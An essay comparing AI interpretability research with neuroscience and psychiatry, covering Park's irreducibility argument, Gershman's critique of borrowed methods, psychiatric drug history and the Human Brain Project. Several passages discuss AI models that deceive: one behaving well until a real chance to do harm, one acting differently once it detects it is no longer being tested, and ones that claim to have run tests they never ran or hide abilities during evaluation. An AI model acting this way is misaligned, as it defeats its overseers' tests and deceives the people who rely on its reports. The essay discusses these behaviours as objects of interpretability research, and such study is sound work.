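Park thinks an advanced AI interacting with its surroundings will resemble an ecosystem. The most efficient way to predict its behaviour would then be to run it in the exact environment where it will work, and studying its internal data would offer no shortcut. He takes the brain as a precedent and cites the Human Brain Project, an expensive European attempt to simulate one. He grants that researchers can read a network far more easily than a brain, but expects this to speed them up only moderately. He thinks simple models based on sound first principles can still make reliable but narrow predictions. His example is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why most sexually reproducing species have about as many sons as daughters, which is precise but covers only one trait.

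The best reply came from Erik, a commenter on the post. He pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Safety may need only coarse predictions like this. For example, researchers might find a computation that checks whether the model is still in a test environment, alter that computation's output and see whether the model starts trying to scam people. Erik called this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but said that nothing in Park's argument rules it out. Another commenter, Beth, observed that people predict one another well enough from goals and habits, although humans are presumably as irreducible as any AI.

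Park agreed with Beth, and conceded to Erik that systems neuroscience has had some success with coarse-grained information. He still argued that interpretability won't advance fast enough, and worried that predictions from internal data may fail in unfamiliar conditions. Both points are reasonable, but neither follows from irreducibility. One commenter noted that every science above fundamental physics relies on coarse models, which work well in chemistry and poorly in ecology, and that it is hard to know in advance which field interpretability will resemble.

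Running the model is also a poor substitute in the case that worries people most. A deceptive model might behave well until it had a real opportunity to do harm, so a test would have to convince it that the opportunity was real. However, predicting that a chess program will win is easy because the program has one fixed aim, and if a chatbot has no such aim, there may be no equally simple prediction about it.

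### Borrowed tools, borrowed faults

The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman, in his 2026 Transmitter essay *Trading places*, gives a reason for pessimism that does not depend on picking a precedent. Interpretability researchers have borrowed or reinvented many of neuroscience's methods, such as recording what a neuron responds to and silencing parts of a circuit. If these methods give misleading answers about brains, they can also do so about artificial networks.

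For Gershman, a causal explanation is a prediction that survives interventions. The drug L-DOPA relieves Parkinson's disease by raising levels of the chemical messenger dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. A program could use the headaches to predict which patients will improve, but that prediction would fail once patients took a painkiller, while the link through dopamine would still hold. Researchers have to manipulate a system's parts to find such links, and Gershman argues that the standard manipulations are misleading.

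Gershman describes two kinds of illusion, both of which researchers found in artificial networks. In a localisation illusion, changing a group of components changes one behaviour, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the behaviour is located there. The other kind affects methods that reduce the activity of many neurons to a few dimensions. The simplified description can fit a model's behaviour on the data used to build it but fail on new data. Gershman also cites mathematical results suggesting that a complete account of a circuit can require an impractical number of experiments, and notes that neuroscience's tools have failed on even modestly complex computing circuits.

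This weakens optimism that rests only on better access, since a flawed method gives flawed answers even with perfect data. But it doesn't show that progress will be slow. Researchers discovered the illusions because they could rerun a network under new conditions and compare the results, which is much harder to do with an animal.

### What systems neuroscience has delivered

Neuroscience has produced some superb explanations. In 1952 the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an account of the nerve impulse, based on experiments with the giant nerve fibre of the squid:

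C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, C its capacity to hold charge, and I the current an experimenter supplies. The last three terms are flows of sodium, potassium and a small leak, each with a maximum conductance g and a voltage E at which the flow stops. The variables m, h and n change with the voltage and describe how open the routes for sodium and potassium are. When the voltage rises, m grows quickly and sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage further. Then h falls and n grows, so the sodium flow stops and potassium flows out, ending the pulse. Zador uses this as an example of what a theory should be, short enough for a person to run in her head. It is also a short, true account of one behaviour of the brain, although nobody can summarise the brain as a whole.

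Some of the practical benefits came before the theory. Doctors were using cocaine to numb patients' eyes for surgery in 1884 and phenytoin to control epileptic seizures by 1938, and both drugs act largely by blocking the sodium flow that Hodgkin and Huxley explained later. The theory did eventually prove useful in medicine. Denis Noble adapted the equations to heart cells in 1962, and drug developers now use models descended from his to check whether a compound might disturb the heartbeat.

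In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to bars of light at particular angles. Zador credits this work with a framework that spread to other senses and inspired convolutional networks, the image classifiers in which Olah and colleagues later found curve detectors. So one of its largest practical payoffs came decades later, in computing. In neuroscience, the link between the activity of visual neurons and what a person perceives is still a "lingering mystery", according to the title of one essay in The Transmitter's *The big picture*. Hubel and Wiesel's most direct contribution to medicine came from a different experiment. In the 1960s they closed one eye of young kittens for some months and found that the eye remained nearly blind after they reopened it, which did not happen in adult cats. Eye surgeons took this as a reason to remove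 cataracts from babies early.

The field's tools have improved greatly since then. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, recording all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would not be possible until after 2200, although optical methods have already exceeded that pace in small animals. Serre and Pavlick (2025) report in *From Prediction to Understanding* that electrical probes can now follow thousands of neurons over long periods. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, could record every neuron in a network from the start.

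Neuroscientists also learned to control neurons precisely. In 2005 Edward Boyden, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues showed that a gene from a green alga makes neurons fire when light strikes them. With this technique, optogenetics, researchers can switch chosen cells on and off within thousandths of a second. It transformed laboratory work, but the first published report that it had helped a patient came only in 2021, when a blind man regained limited vision after researchers made cells in his retina sensitive to light.

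John Krakauer and colleagues (2017) argued in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that tools like optogenetics had distorted the field's priorities. They wrote that an intervention can test whether some neurons cause a behaviour, but that understanding comes from analysing the behaviour into its parts, which researchers should usually do first. For a language model, this would mean recording which sums it gets wrong before looking for its addition circuit. Errors that cluster where a digit must be carried would suggest a different procedure from answers that are roughly the right size. This would take little work and give researchers a definite hypothesis to test.

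Parkinson's disease is a clear example of a useful treatment developed without a detailed understanding of the brain. In 1960 Oleh Hornykiewicz's laboratory in Vienna reported that people who died with the disease had very little dopamine in certain parts of the brain. The following year, doctors injected patients with L-DOPA, which the brain converts to dopamine, and by 1967 George Cotzias had shown large benefits from high oral doses. The discovery of a chemical shortage led to an effective treatment within seven years, without a map of any circuit.

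Deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes deliver constant pulses to a small region of the brain, came largely from surgery. In 1952 the American surgeon Irving Cooper accidentally damaged an artery while operating on a patient with Parkinson's disease. He tied it off and stopped the operation, and the patient's tremor and stiffness disappeared. Surgeons later destroyed small areas deep in the brain to relieve tremor, first using an electric current to check their position. In 1987 Alim-Louis Benabid, a surgeon in Grenoble, noticed that rapid pulses stopped the tremor without destroying tissue, and his team began leaving the electrodes in place.

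Circuit research then improved the treatment. In 1990 Hagai Bergman, Thomas Wichmann and Mahlon DeLong reported that destroying a small structure called the subthalamic nucleus relieved similar symptoms in monkeys, and Benabid's team was stimulating it in people by 1993. Neurologists still disagree about why the stimulation works. This history suggests that partial knowledge of a circuit can be valuable when there is already a crude treatment to improve, which is more encouraging for interpretability than the sceptics allow. But the crude treatment came from trial and observation, as have most methods so far for making AI models behave as intended.

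### Studying how networks learn

Other critics think interpretability researchers are copying the wrong part of biology. Lillicrap and Kording point out that students can learn the code for training an image classifier, which is less than 100 lines long, but nobody understands the millions of weights it produces. They conclude that researchers should study what is simple, which is the network's architecture, its training objective and the rule that adjusts its weights. Knowing these also lets an engineer build a different system, which a list of finished weights does not. They likewise recommend that neuroscientists study how the brain learns to work instead of how the finished brain works.

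Neuroscientists would have difficulty following this advice. In *BI 219 Xaq Pitkow*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, Pitkow calls learning the "biggest gaping hole" in neuroscience, because nobody knows what rule the brain follows and nobody can yet measure it. The learning rule for an artificial network is known exactly, so Lillicrap and Kording's proposal suits AI better than the field they wrote it for. But AI developers already understand the training code of every model they release, and that knowledge doesn't tell them whether a particular model will lie.

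Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, applies a version of this view to particular models. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she draws on evolutionary biology to argue that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of training. Some structures in a finished network may be vestigial, like an organ that a species no longer uses. For example, many image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, which suggests that the classifiers didn't need them.

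Saphra also thinks that editing a finished model is not enough to establish causes. If silencing a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may produce French, or it may just interact strongly with other parts that do. Watching a model train gives a further check, because a structure and the ability it supports should appear together. In one type of language model, her team saw a certain internal structure form and the model's grasp of difficult grammar improve sharply right afterwards. Comparing training runs from many random starting points is another check, since a link that holds across all of them is unlikely to be an accident.

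Few people can do this with the largest models. Companies rarely share the intermediate versions of a model, and outsiders almost never see more than one training run of a large one. A developer could study its own saved versions, but the largest runs are too expensive to repeat dozens of times. For now the method is better suited to alignment science, which can learn from small models, than to certifying a particular large model.

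### Working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott propose representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons rather than individual neurons or circuits. A researcher might give a model many pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they ask for an honest or a dishonest answer, then find the direction in its activations that best separates the two groups. The researcher can use that direction both as a probe for honesty and as a steering vector. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, and he and Hiscott report that it has made models more honest, harder to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge. They also note that models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, so single components may matter less than their organisation.

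Serre and Pavlick report that a steering vector for antonyms, which makes a model answer "good" with "bad", also works in other contexts.

Neuroscience offers this approach some support. L-DOPA and deep brain stimulation act on large numbers of cells at once, and both reached patients long before anyone could trace the circuits involved. There is also a mathematical reason to hope that large populations can be described simply. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, which could be recovered from its spontaneous activity alone. That network was linear, however, and therefore much simpler than a brain or a language model.

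Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a compact description at this level can work for complex tasks. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and their past quickly stops mattering, but each neuron in a brain may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. Gershman's illusions are a more practical objection, since a method that reduces activity to a few dimensions can work on the data used to build it and fail on other data. Hendrycks and Hiscott raise the same problem of unusual cases against circuits, and it applies to representation engineering too.

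Treatments that nobody fully understands are acceptable in medicine partly because doctors can see how the patient responds. A clinician can raise the current of a brain stimulator until the tremor stops, lower it if speech begins to slur, and adjust it again months later. Developers can tune an honesty vector in much the same way if they can recognise the model's lies. For lies they cannot recognise, they would have to trust the vector's reading on inputs unlike those they used to find it.

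## Psychiatry: better tools for studying the brain, few new treatments

Circuit research helped refine the treatment of Parkinson's disease, but psychiatry, which draws on the same science, has benefited much less. Since the 1980s researchers have gained brain scanners, cheap gene sequencing and ways to switch chosen cells on and off, yet most people with depression or schizophrenia still take drugs that act on the brain much as drugs from the 1950s did. This is the clearest example of a translational gap, a delay or failure in turning scientific understanding into working treatments.

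### Two directors look back

Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, directed the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main public funder of research on mental illness, from 2002 to 2015. According to Undark (2022), he devoted the bulk of a $20 billion budget to neuroscience and genomics. He hoped to find a biomarker for depression (a measurable sign of the illness, such as one a blood test could detect) or a molecule that a new schizophrenia drug could act on, but he found neither.

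Boston University's *The Science Guy* describes Thomas Insel asking how to cut suicides by at least 20% in five years and 40% in ten. The US suicide rate rose by about a fifth while he directed the National Institute of Mental Health. When he left for Google, he told New Scientist that he had seen no improvement in either illness or deaths from serious mental illness (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Despair about mental health research?*). In a passage from his book *Healing* (2022) that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, he writes that he should have been able to help "bend the curves for death and disability" but didn't.

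In NPR's *In 'Healing,' a doctor calls for an overhaul of the mental health* (2022), Insel traces his change of mind to a talk he gave to patients' families in 2015. He was presenting successes with stem cells and gene variants when a man stood up and said, "Our house is on fire, and you're talking about the chemistry of the paint." The man's son had schizophrenia and had been hospitalized five times, jailed three times and had attempted suicide twice.

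Insel still calls the science spectacular and doesn't regret his funding decisions. He mostly blames the American care system, which fails to provide treatments that already work. For example, young people often recover from a first episode of psychosis if they get a combination of medication, psychological therapy, family involvement and help with school or work. In *The Uphill Path to Mental Health*, the psychiatrist E. Fuller Torrey says NIMH deserves more blame than Insel gives it, because Insel moved money to basic research from clinical research that might have helped people who were already ill.

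The failure of care has no close parallel in AI, because a developer who finds a fix for a model can apply it to every copy. The failure to find new treatments is more relevant. Steven Hyman, who ran NIMH before Insel, wrote in 2012 that drug discovery for the main psychiatric disorders was "at a near standstill" (quoted in *Pathways to new drug discovery in neuropsychiatry*). In *Psychiatric Drug Development*, Hyman (2013) reports that GlaxoSmithKline had closed its psychiatric laboratories and that Pfizer and AstraZeneca had cut back sharply, although psychiatric drugs had been among the industry's most profitable products. The companies did not know the molecular and cellular causes of the disorders, animal tests had predicted poorly, and no biomarker could show whether a trial was succeeding. US regulators approved 101 new drugs in 2019 and 2020, two of them for psychiatric disorders,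 according to *Repurposing Drugs via Network Analysis*.

### Drugs first, explanations later

Doctors found the first modern psychiatric drugs by accident, most of them within about ten years. Hyman recounts that in 1949 John Cade, who was interested in uric acid, gave guinea pigs its lithium salt and saw them become calm. He realised that the lithium was responsible and soon tried it on patients with mania. Chlorpromazine started out as an antihistamine. The French surgeon Henri Laborit tested it as a preparation for anaesthesia, noticed that it sedated people, and suggested that the psychiatrists Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker try it on agitated patients. Its real benefit turned out to be reducing hallucinations and delusions, with sedation as a side effect.

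Iproniazid failed as a tuberculosis drug but greatly improved the mood of the chronically ill patients in its trial. Chemists trying to improve on chlorpromazine developed imipramine, which did nothing for psychosis but relieved depression.

Researchers then used the drugs to learn about the brain. Julius Axelrod and his colleagues discovered that nerve cells pump chemical messengers back in after releasing them, and imipramine blocks this pump. Arvid Carlsson inferred that antipsychotic drugs block dopamine receptors. Hyman argues that these findings do not show that schizophrenia is an excess of dopamine. He points out that morphine relieves pain, but nobody thinks a broken leg hurts because the body is short of opiates. Likewise, if steering a model with a vector makes it more honest, it does not follow that the model lied because it lacked whatever the vector represents.

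The drugs discovered by accident also shaped the search for new ones. A rat in a beaker of cold water swims for a while and then floats, and imipramine makes it swim for longer. Companies screened new compounds for the same effect, although nobody had shown that the test modelled human depression. An early sign of a mismatch was that a single dose changes the rat's behaviour, while patients usually need several weeks of treatment. Many compounds that passed such tests became approved drugs, but nearly all of them worked in the same way as the original drugs. Hyman suspects that companies discarded good drugs because they worked differently. Interpretability researchers could repeat this mistake if they judged a new lie detector by whether it agrees with existing behavioural tests, because they would then reject it for catching lies that those tests miss.

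Later drugs are safer, which has allowed far more people to take them. But Hyman reports that the newest antidepressants work no better than imipramine, and that only clozapine, which dates from the 1960s, clearly works better than chlorpromazine for some patients, for reasons that are still unknown. *A Comprehensive Review of Novel FDA-Approved Psychiatric Medications (2018-2022)* reports that antidepressants help about half of patients and that about a third of people with schizophrenia do not respond to treatment.

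### Why scans and genes did not give a test

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Before a scan could identify people who are depressed, it would have to give roughly the same result each time the same person was scanned. Researchers measure this with the intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), where B is the variance between people and W is the variance between repeated measurements of one person. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* reports that in 2020 Maxwell Elliott and colleagues combined 90 studies of scans taken during a task and found an average intraclass correlation of 0.397. By the usual guidelines, anything below 0.4 is poor.

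Noise this large hides real links. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. If a scan has a reliability of 0.397 and a good questionnaire has a reliability of 0.94, a true correlation of 0.30 would look like about 0.18.

Noise is only part of the problem. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens et al., 2022) used three large collections of scans, covering about 50,000 people, to measure how strongly differences between brains correlate with differences in mental ability and psychiatric symptoms. In 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01, and only the strongest 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that held up in a second sample was 0.16. The thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can be measured with a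 reliability above 0.96, but its correlations with symptoms were also tiny. Even a perfect scanner would therefore not have produced a test for mental illness from these data.

Psychiatric imaging had relied on samples far too small for such weak effects. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% threshold requires about 7.85/r² people. For r = 0.06 that is about 2,200, which agrees with the estimate Marek and colleagues reached by resampling their data. Scanning each person for an hour, at about $1,000 an hour, would cost about $2.2 million. The median study had about 25 people. At that size, chance alone can move a correlation by 0.52 in either direction, so two teams could find opposite results without either making a mistake. With fewer than 500 people, only around 5% of significant findings replicated.

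Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argue that studies don't always need thousands of people, because models that combine signals from the whole brain can replicate in smaller samples. Marek and colleagues had also found that such models gave stronger correlations. The highest in new data was 0.39, for a test of acquired knowledge, and correlations with psychiatric symptoms were lower. They add that small studies remain valuable when researchers scan the same person repeatedly or change something and watch the effect.

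Imaging did suggest at least one treatment. Helen Mayberg's group found that a small region at the front of the brain was overactive in depression, and in 2005 reported that stimulating it with electrodes had helped four of six patients who had not responded to other treatments. A later company trial with 90 patients found no significant advantage over electrodes that were switched off.

Genetics went through a similar correction. Early researchers picked a few genes that seemed relevant to depression, often because they affected serotonin, and reported links in small samples. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied genes in samples of between about 62,000 and 443,000 people, and found that they were no more strongly linked to depression than genes chosen at random. Searches of the whole genome in very large samples have produced solid findings. Hyman counted about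 75 places in the genome linked with schizophrenia by the end of 2012, up from a handful in 2008, and a 2022 study raised the number to 287. But each place typically adds very little risk, so even hundreds of them do not reveal an obvious target for a drug.

### Learned helplessness

In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks that the dogs could not stop. The dogs later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference, and this idea became a leading psychological explanation of depression.

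A second explanation fits the same behaviour. Passivity may be an animal's default response to prolonged shock, and an animal that finds a way to stop the shock may learn to suppress that response. On this view, it was the animals with control that learned something. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that both explanations predicted the same result in every shock experiment, so decades of watching behaviour could not show which was right.

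In 2005, Jose Amat and colleagues published an experiment that could distinguish the two explanations. They let rats stop shocks by turning a wheel, while silencing a region at the front of the rats' brains, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. If helplessness is learned, these rats should have been fine, because they had control. If passivity is the default and control suppresses it through this region, they should have become passive. The rats learned to use the wheel as usual, but in a new task a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. Maier and Seligman acknowledged in print in 2016 that they had had the explanation backwards.

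No approved treatment seems to have come from this reversal. It suggests that therapists should give depressed people experiences of control and worry less about unteaching helplessness, but Aaron Beck's cognitive therapy, developed in the 1960s, already involved setting patients small tasks they could complete. That therapy helps whichever explanation is right. Identifying a brain region that matters in rats is also only an early step toward a drug. Getting the mechanism right, about forty years after the first experiments, was a scientific achievement, but it changed little for patients.

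An interpretability researcher could run the equivalent of the silencing experiment in an afternoon, but she would first have to think of the rival explanation. An ablation result that fits her preferred explanation is weak evidence if it fits the rival as well.

### The recent exceptions

Psychiatry has had some genuinely new drugs since 2019. The 2023 review *Finding new and better treatments for psychiatric disorders* sees "light at the end of the tunnel" but acknowledges that progress had been slow and disappointing. How each drug was developed is as informative as its existence.

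In the 1990s Eli Lilly tested xanomeline as an Alzheimer's drug, hoping it would improve memory by stimulating receptors for the messenger acetylcholine. The company noticed that it also reduced patients' hallucinations and delusions, but it caused too much nausea and vomiting to use. Another company, Karuna, later paired it with trospium, a bladder drug that blocks the same receptors but barely enters the brain, so it counteracts xanomeline's effects on the gut. US regulators approved the combination for schizophrenia in September 2024, the first new type of antipsychotic in decades. In April 2025 Bristol Myers Squibb, which owns the drug, reported a trial in which patients added it to an older antipsychotic. Their symptom scores fell by 14.3 points, compared with 12.2 for patients who added a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

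Emraclidine, a drug designed from knowledge of how xanomeline works, did worse than xanomeline. It acts mainly on the one type of acetylcholine receptor that many researchers thought was responsible for xanomeline's benefit. In November 2024, AbbVie announced that emraclidine had failed to beat placebo in two trials.

Esketamine is one of the two mirror-image forms of ketamine, an anaesthetic that doctors have used since 1970. A small trial published in 2000 found that ketamine could relieve depression within hours, and regulators approved esketamine as a nasal spray in 2019 for patients whom other drugs had not helped. Researchers still disagree about how it works.

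The neurosteroid drugs are the best evidence that understanding a mechanism first can lead to a psychiatric treatment. In 1986 researchers showed that certain products of the hormone progesterone strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger. Levels of one of them, allopregnanolone, fall steeply after childbirth, which suggested a cause of postnatal depression and a treatment. Regulators approved an infusion of allopregnanolone in 2019, 33 years after the 1986 finding. They approved a related pill, zuranolone, in 2023, but declined to approve it for depression in general.

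### AI psychiatry

In July 2025 Jack Lindsey, who led the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, announced an "AI psychiatry" team at Anthropic to study models' personas and motivations and how these lead to strange behaviour. Other researchers have given models psychiatric questionnaires. In one study GPT-4's answers scored as highly anxious after it was given stories of trauma, and as less anxious after a relaxation exercise.

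Schulz and Scheuber doubt that such results show anything like anxiety, because a model's training text already describes how people answer these questionnaires. They asked models from other developers to predict what a person would score after reading the same stories. Three of the models correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall, so the result may be just a plausible continuation of the text. Schulz and Scheuber then audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states. Most had compared the machine with an identical copy without the same history, which psychiatrists cannot do with patients. None had ruled out training text as the explanation, and the three that tested one psychiatric theory against its rivals were inconclusive.

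### Which obstacles a neural network shares

Interpretability researchers don't face several of psychiatry's obstacles. Hyman told Science News' *No New Meds* that with a brain you can't "open up the hood, take out a chunk and see what's happening". Researchers can do this to a model without harming anyone. A model's runs repeat exactly, so recordings of them are as reliable as they can be, and researchers can test a change on thousands of prompts overnight, whereas a new drug takes 13 to 15 years. Interpretability researchers also routinely use the two study designs that Marek and colleagues recommend, repeated measurement of one subject and deliberate intervention. But Hyman thinks that opening up the brain probably wouldn't make things much clearer even if doctors could do it. The measurements of cortical thickness support him a little, since they were nearly noiseless and still gave almost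 no information about symptoms.

Psychiatry, like AI interpretability, lacks an agreed ground truth. The standard American manual defines major depression as at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Two patients with the diagnosis may therefore share only one symptom. If the label covers several illnesses, a search for a single biomarker will fail however good the scanner is.

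"Deceptive" may be a label of the same kind. It could cover a model that claims to have run a test it never ran, one that praises a bad poem, one that hides its abilities during an evaluation and one that plays a liar in a story. People disagree about which of these count, and they may not share a mechanism. Anyone who trains a probe for deception has to decide first which cases count, and the probe's false alarms will partly reflect that choice.

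Unlike psychiatrists, AI researchers can plant a flaw themselves, as in the exercise Amodei describes, so they know the right answer from the start. Models with planted flaws serve the same purpose as rats in drug research and have the same weakness. Hyman's condition for using an animal as a model of a human disease is that both have the same underlying mechanism, and deception that researchers plant in an AI model may work differently from deception that arises in ordinary training. Researchers could test this by collecting cases that arose in ordinary training and that people caught from behaviour alone, then counting how many a probe built on the planted cases would have flagged.

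## The Human Brain Project and its unmet promises

At a TED conference in July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that his team could build a detailed computer model of the human brain within ten years, and that a hologram would then come and talk to the audience (Markram, 2009, *A brain in a supercomputer*). The European Union later spent hundreds of millions of euros on the Human Brain Project, which grew out of this idea. Nobody has yet simulated a human brain in the detail he described.

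### The scientific bet

Markram worked at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, where he and IBM had started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a small block of rat cortex. He thought the theory was largely finished. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations describe how a neuron fires, other equations describe how neurons signal to each other, and he said that simulating the cortex would take only a handful of them. The remaining needs, in his view, were measurement and computing power, at about one laptop per neuron. He expected the brain's abilities to emerge from a detailed enough simulation. If researchers stimulated the model with a picture of a rose, he said, the rose had "got to be there" somewhere in the electrical activity.

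In October 2015 Markram and his colleagues published the fullest test of this bet, a reconstruction of about 0.3 cubic millimetres of cortex from two-week-old rats. It contained about 31,000 neurons of 207 types, joined by about 37 million synapses. They had measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of many cells but only a small sample of the connections, so they inferred the rest from rules about where the branches of neighbouring cells could touch.

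The model reproduced several findings from living tissue without being adjusted to match them. At a high concentration of calcium, the simulated cells fired together in waves, as real cells do in a dish. At a lower concentration they fired more independently, as real cells do in an animal. Some cells closely followed the activity of their neighbours and others fired independently of it, as in real cortex. This was a considerable achievement, because a model built from measurements of single cells had produced group behaviour that nobody had put in by hand.

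But the simulation could not test whether perception or memory would emerge along with these patterns of activity. Its synapses did not change with experience, and it had no whiskers or eyes and no task to get right or wrong. Markram had acknowledged in 2009 that his simulated tissue was untrained. An artificial network gets nearly all its abilities from training. If the weights within each layer of a language model were randomly shuffled, the model would keep its layout and its mix of strong and weak connections, but it would produce gibberish. Similarly, a reconstruction that gets the wiring right only on average may lose whatever the animal had learned.

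Critics thought the simulation revealed nothing new, according to *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), an article in The Atlantic. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist who models the brain, asked what anyone would learn by going from "a brain in a skull" to a brain in a computer. Markram replied that he had never meant the simulation to do much by itself. He wanted a test bed where scientists could test hypotheses without experimenting on animals. Lindsay found this circular, because building an accurate test bed would already require most of the knowledge scientists wanted to get from it.

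Other scientists on the project compared brain simulation to weather forecasting, which uses small-scale physics to predict global weather. Adrienne Fairhall, a neuroscientist with a background in physics, objected that a brain is about something other than itself, since it takes in information and moves a body. Forecasts are also easier to test, because they can be compared with the next day's weather, while a simulated piece of brain with no body and no task gives researchers little to check.

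### From flagship to open letter

In 2010 the European Commission invited proposals for ten-year "flagship" technology projects of about €1 billion each. In Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, Stefan Theil traces the scheme to officials' fear that Europe was falling behind the US in computing. A jury of 25 experts, whose names the Commission kept secret, chose the Human Brain Project in January 2013, along with a graphene project. Theil reports that at least one juror was a neuroscientist and that the rest came from other fields.

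The public heard that Europe was going to build a brain, but the grant proposal put computing infrastructure for neuroscience first and only "ultimately" aimed to emulate the brain's abilities, as Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) note in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an expert review for the European Commission. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubts that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious" goal.

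The project started in October 2013 and was in crisis within a year. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut most of the cognitive neuroscience research, and 18 laboratories left. That July, neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). More than 150 people signed at first, and about 800 eventually did. They wrote that the approach was too narrow and the governance poor, and asked for a transparent review. If the review could not fix these problems, they wanted the money to go to ordinary research grants. They also pledged not to apply for the project's partner programme unless the Commission acted.

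Frégnac and Laurent (2014) argued in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that large simulations make sense only if data constrain them and they test precise hypotheses. They thought the project had neither a detailed map of the brain's connections nor any hypotheses to test. Defenders had pointed out that biologists also criticised the Human Genome Project at first. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project's goals had been well defined and its difficulties mostly technological.

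A committee of 27 scientists began mediating in autumn 2014 and reported in March 2015. All but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. They found that Markram and two colleagues controlled how the project distributed its money, and that some board members' own projects had benefited. Markram also sat on every advisory board and reported to those same boards. The mediators told the project to set concrete goals it could reach in the time available, restore cognitive neuroscience, and describe its aims honestly. They also wanted it to break the planned simulation into smaller, better-defined problems, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015).

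The project's board had already voted in February 2015 to replace the executive committee with a larger group. The new managers brought back cognitive neuroscience, opened more of the budget to competition and concentrated on data, software and simulators that other scientists could use. Blue Brain, a separate Swiss project, continued under Markram until the end of 2024.

### What the money bought

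The EU planned to pay about €430 million of the project's headline €1 billion budget, and researchers who wanted to join were supposed to raise most of the rest from national agencies and other sources. When the project closed in September 2023, it had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The shortfall came mostly from partners, who supplied about €200 million of a hoped-for €570 million. The boycott may have contributed, but the mediators had also warned that national agencies were reluctant to take part, as Research Professional News reported.

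The project's best-known scientific product is an atlas of about 200 brain areas, which researchers made from thin slices of donated brains and adjusted for differences between people. It helped them identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. The atlas is available through EBRAINS, an online platform with data, models and computing tools. EBRAINS had about 8,500 returning users when the project ended, and in January 2024 the Commission granted €38 million to develop it until 2026.

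The project came closest to clinical use with EPINOV, a trial that recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals. Researchers build a model of each patient's brain from scans to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. Pipa and colleagues were still waiting for the results in 2024. The models describe the activity of whole populations of neurons, without the cell-by-cell detail that Markram considered essential.

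Defenders say the project delivered what it proposed. Katrin Amunts, its scientific director, argues that a shared research infrastructure was the idea from the outset. The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, especially those that counted the institutions using EBRAINS or contributing data to it. Pipa and colleagues call its effect on brain research "transformative". Among the critics, Yves Frégnac, who was a member of the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the open letter, expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and saw none.

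Both accounts can be accurate, because the defenders judge the project by its number of users and the critics by how much it has improved understanding of the brain. Even Pipa and colleagues acknowledge that work linking cells to behaviour is at an early stage.

### Science, management or promise

Bad management explains why the crisis came so soon, and it probably drove away many of the project's best neuroscientists, but it does not explain why the original goal failed. The executive committee was gone by 2015, with more than eight years and most of the money left, and its successors did not simulate the whole brain cell by cell either.

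The science was also premature. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science told Nautilus that nobody had a complete model of even a roundworm with 302 neurons. But scientists often start work before a field is ready, and a project to collect data and build tools could have worked despite that.

The promise seems to have done the most damage. It committed the project to a result that the available data could not support, and it made a useful atlas look like a poor substitute. The graphene project, chosen at the same time under the same scheme, avoided controversy. Scientific American's Theil credits its open structure and its engineering mission of making a known material commercially useful. If O'Leary is right, though, the promise also secured the funding for the atlas, and a modest proposal would have avoided the embarrassment but would not have produced the results.

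### The American alternative

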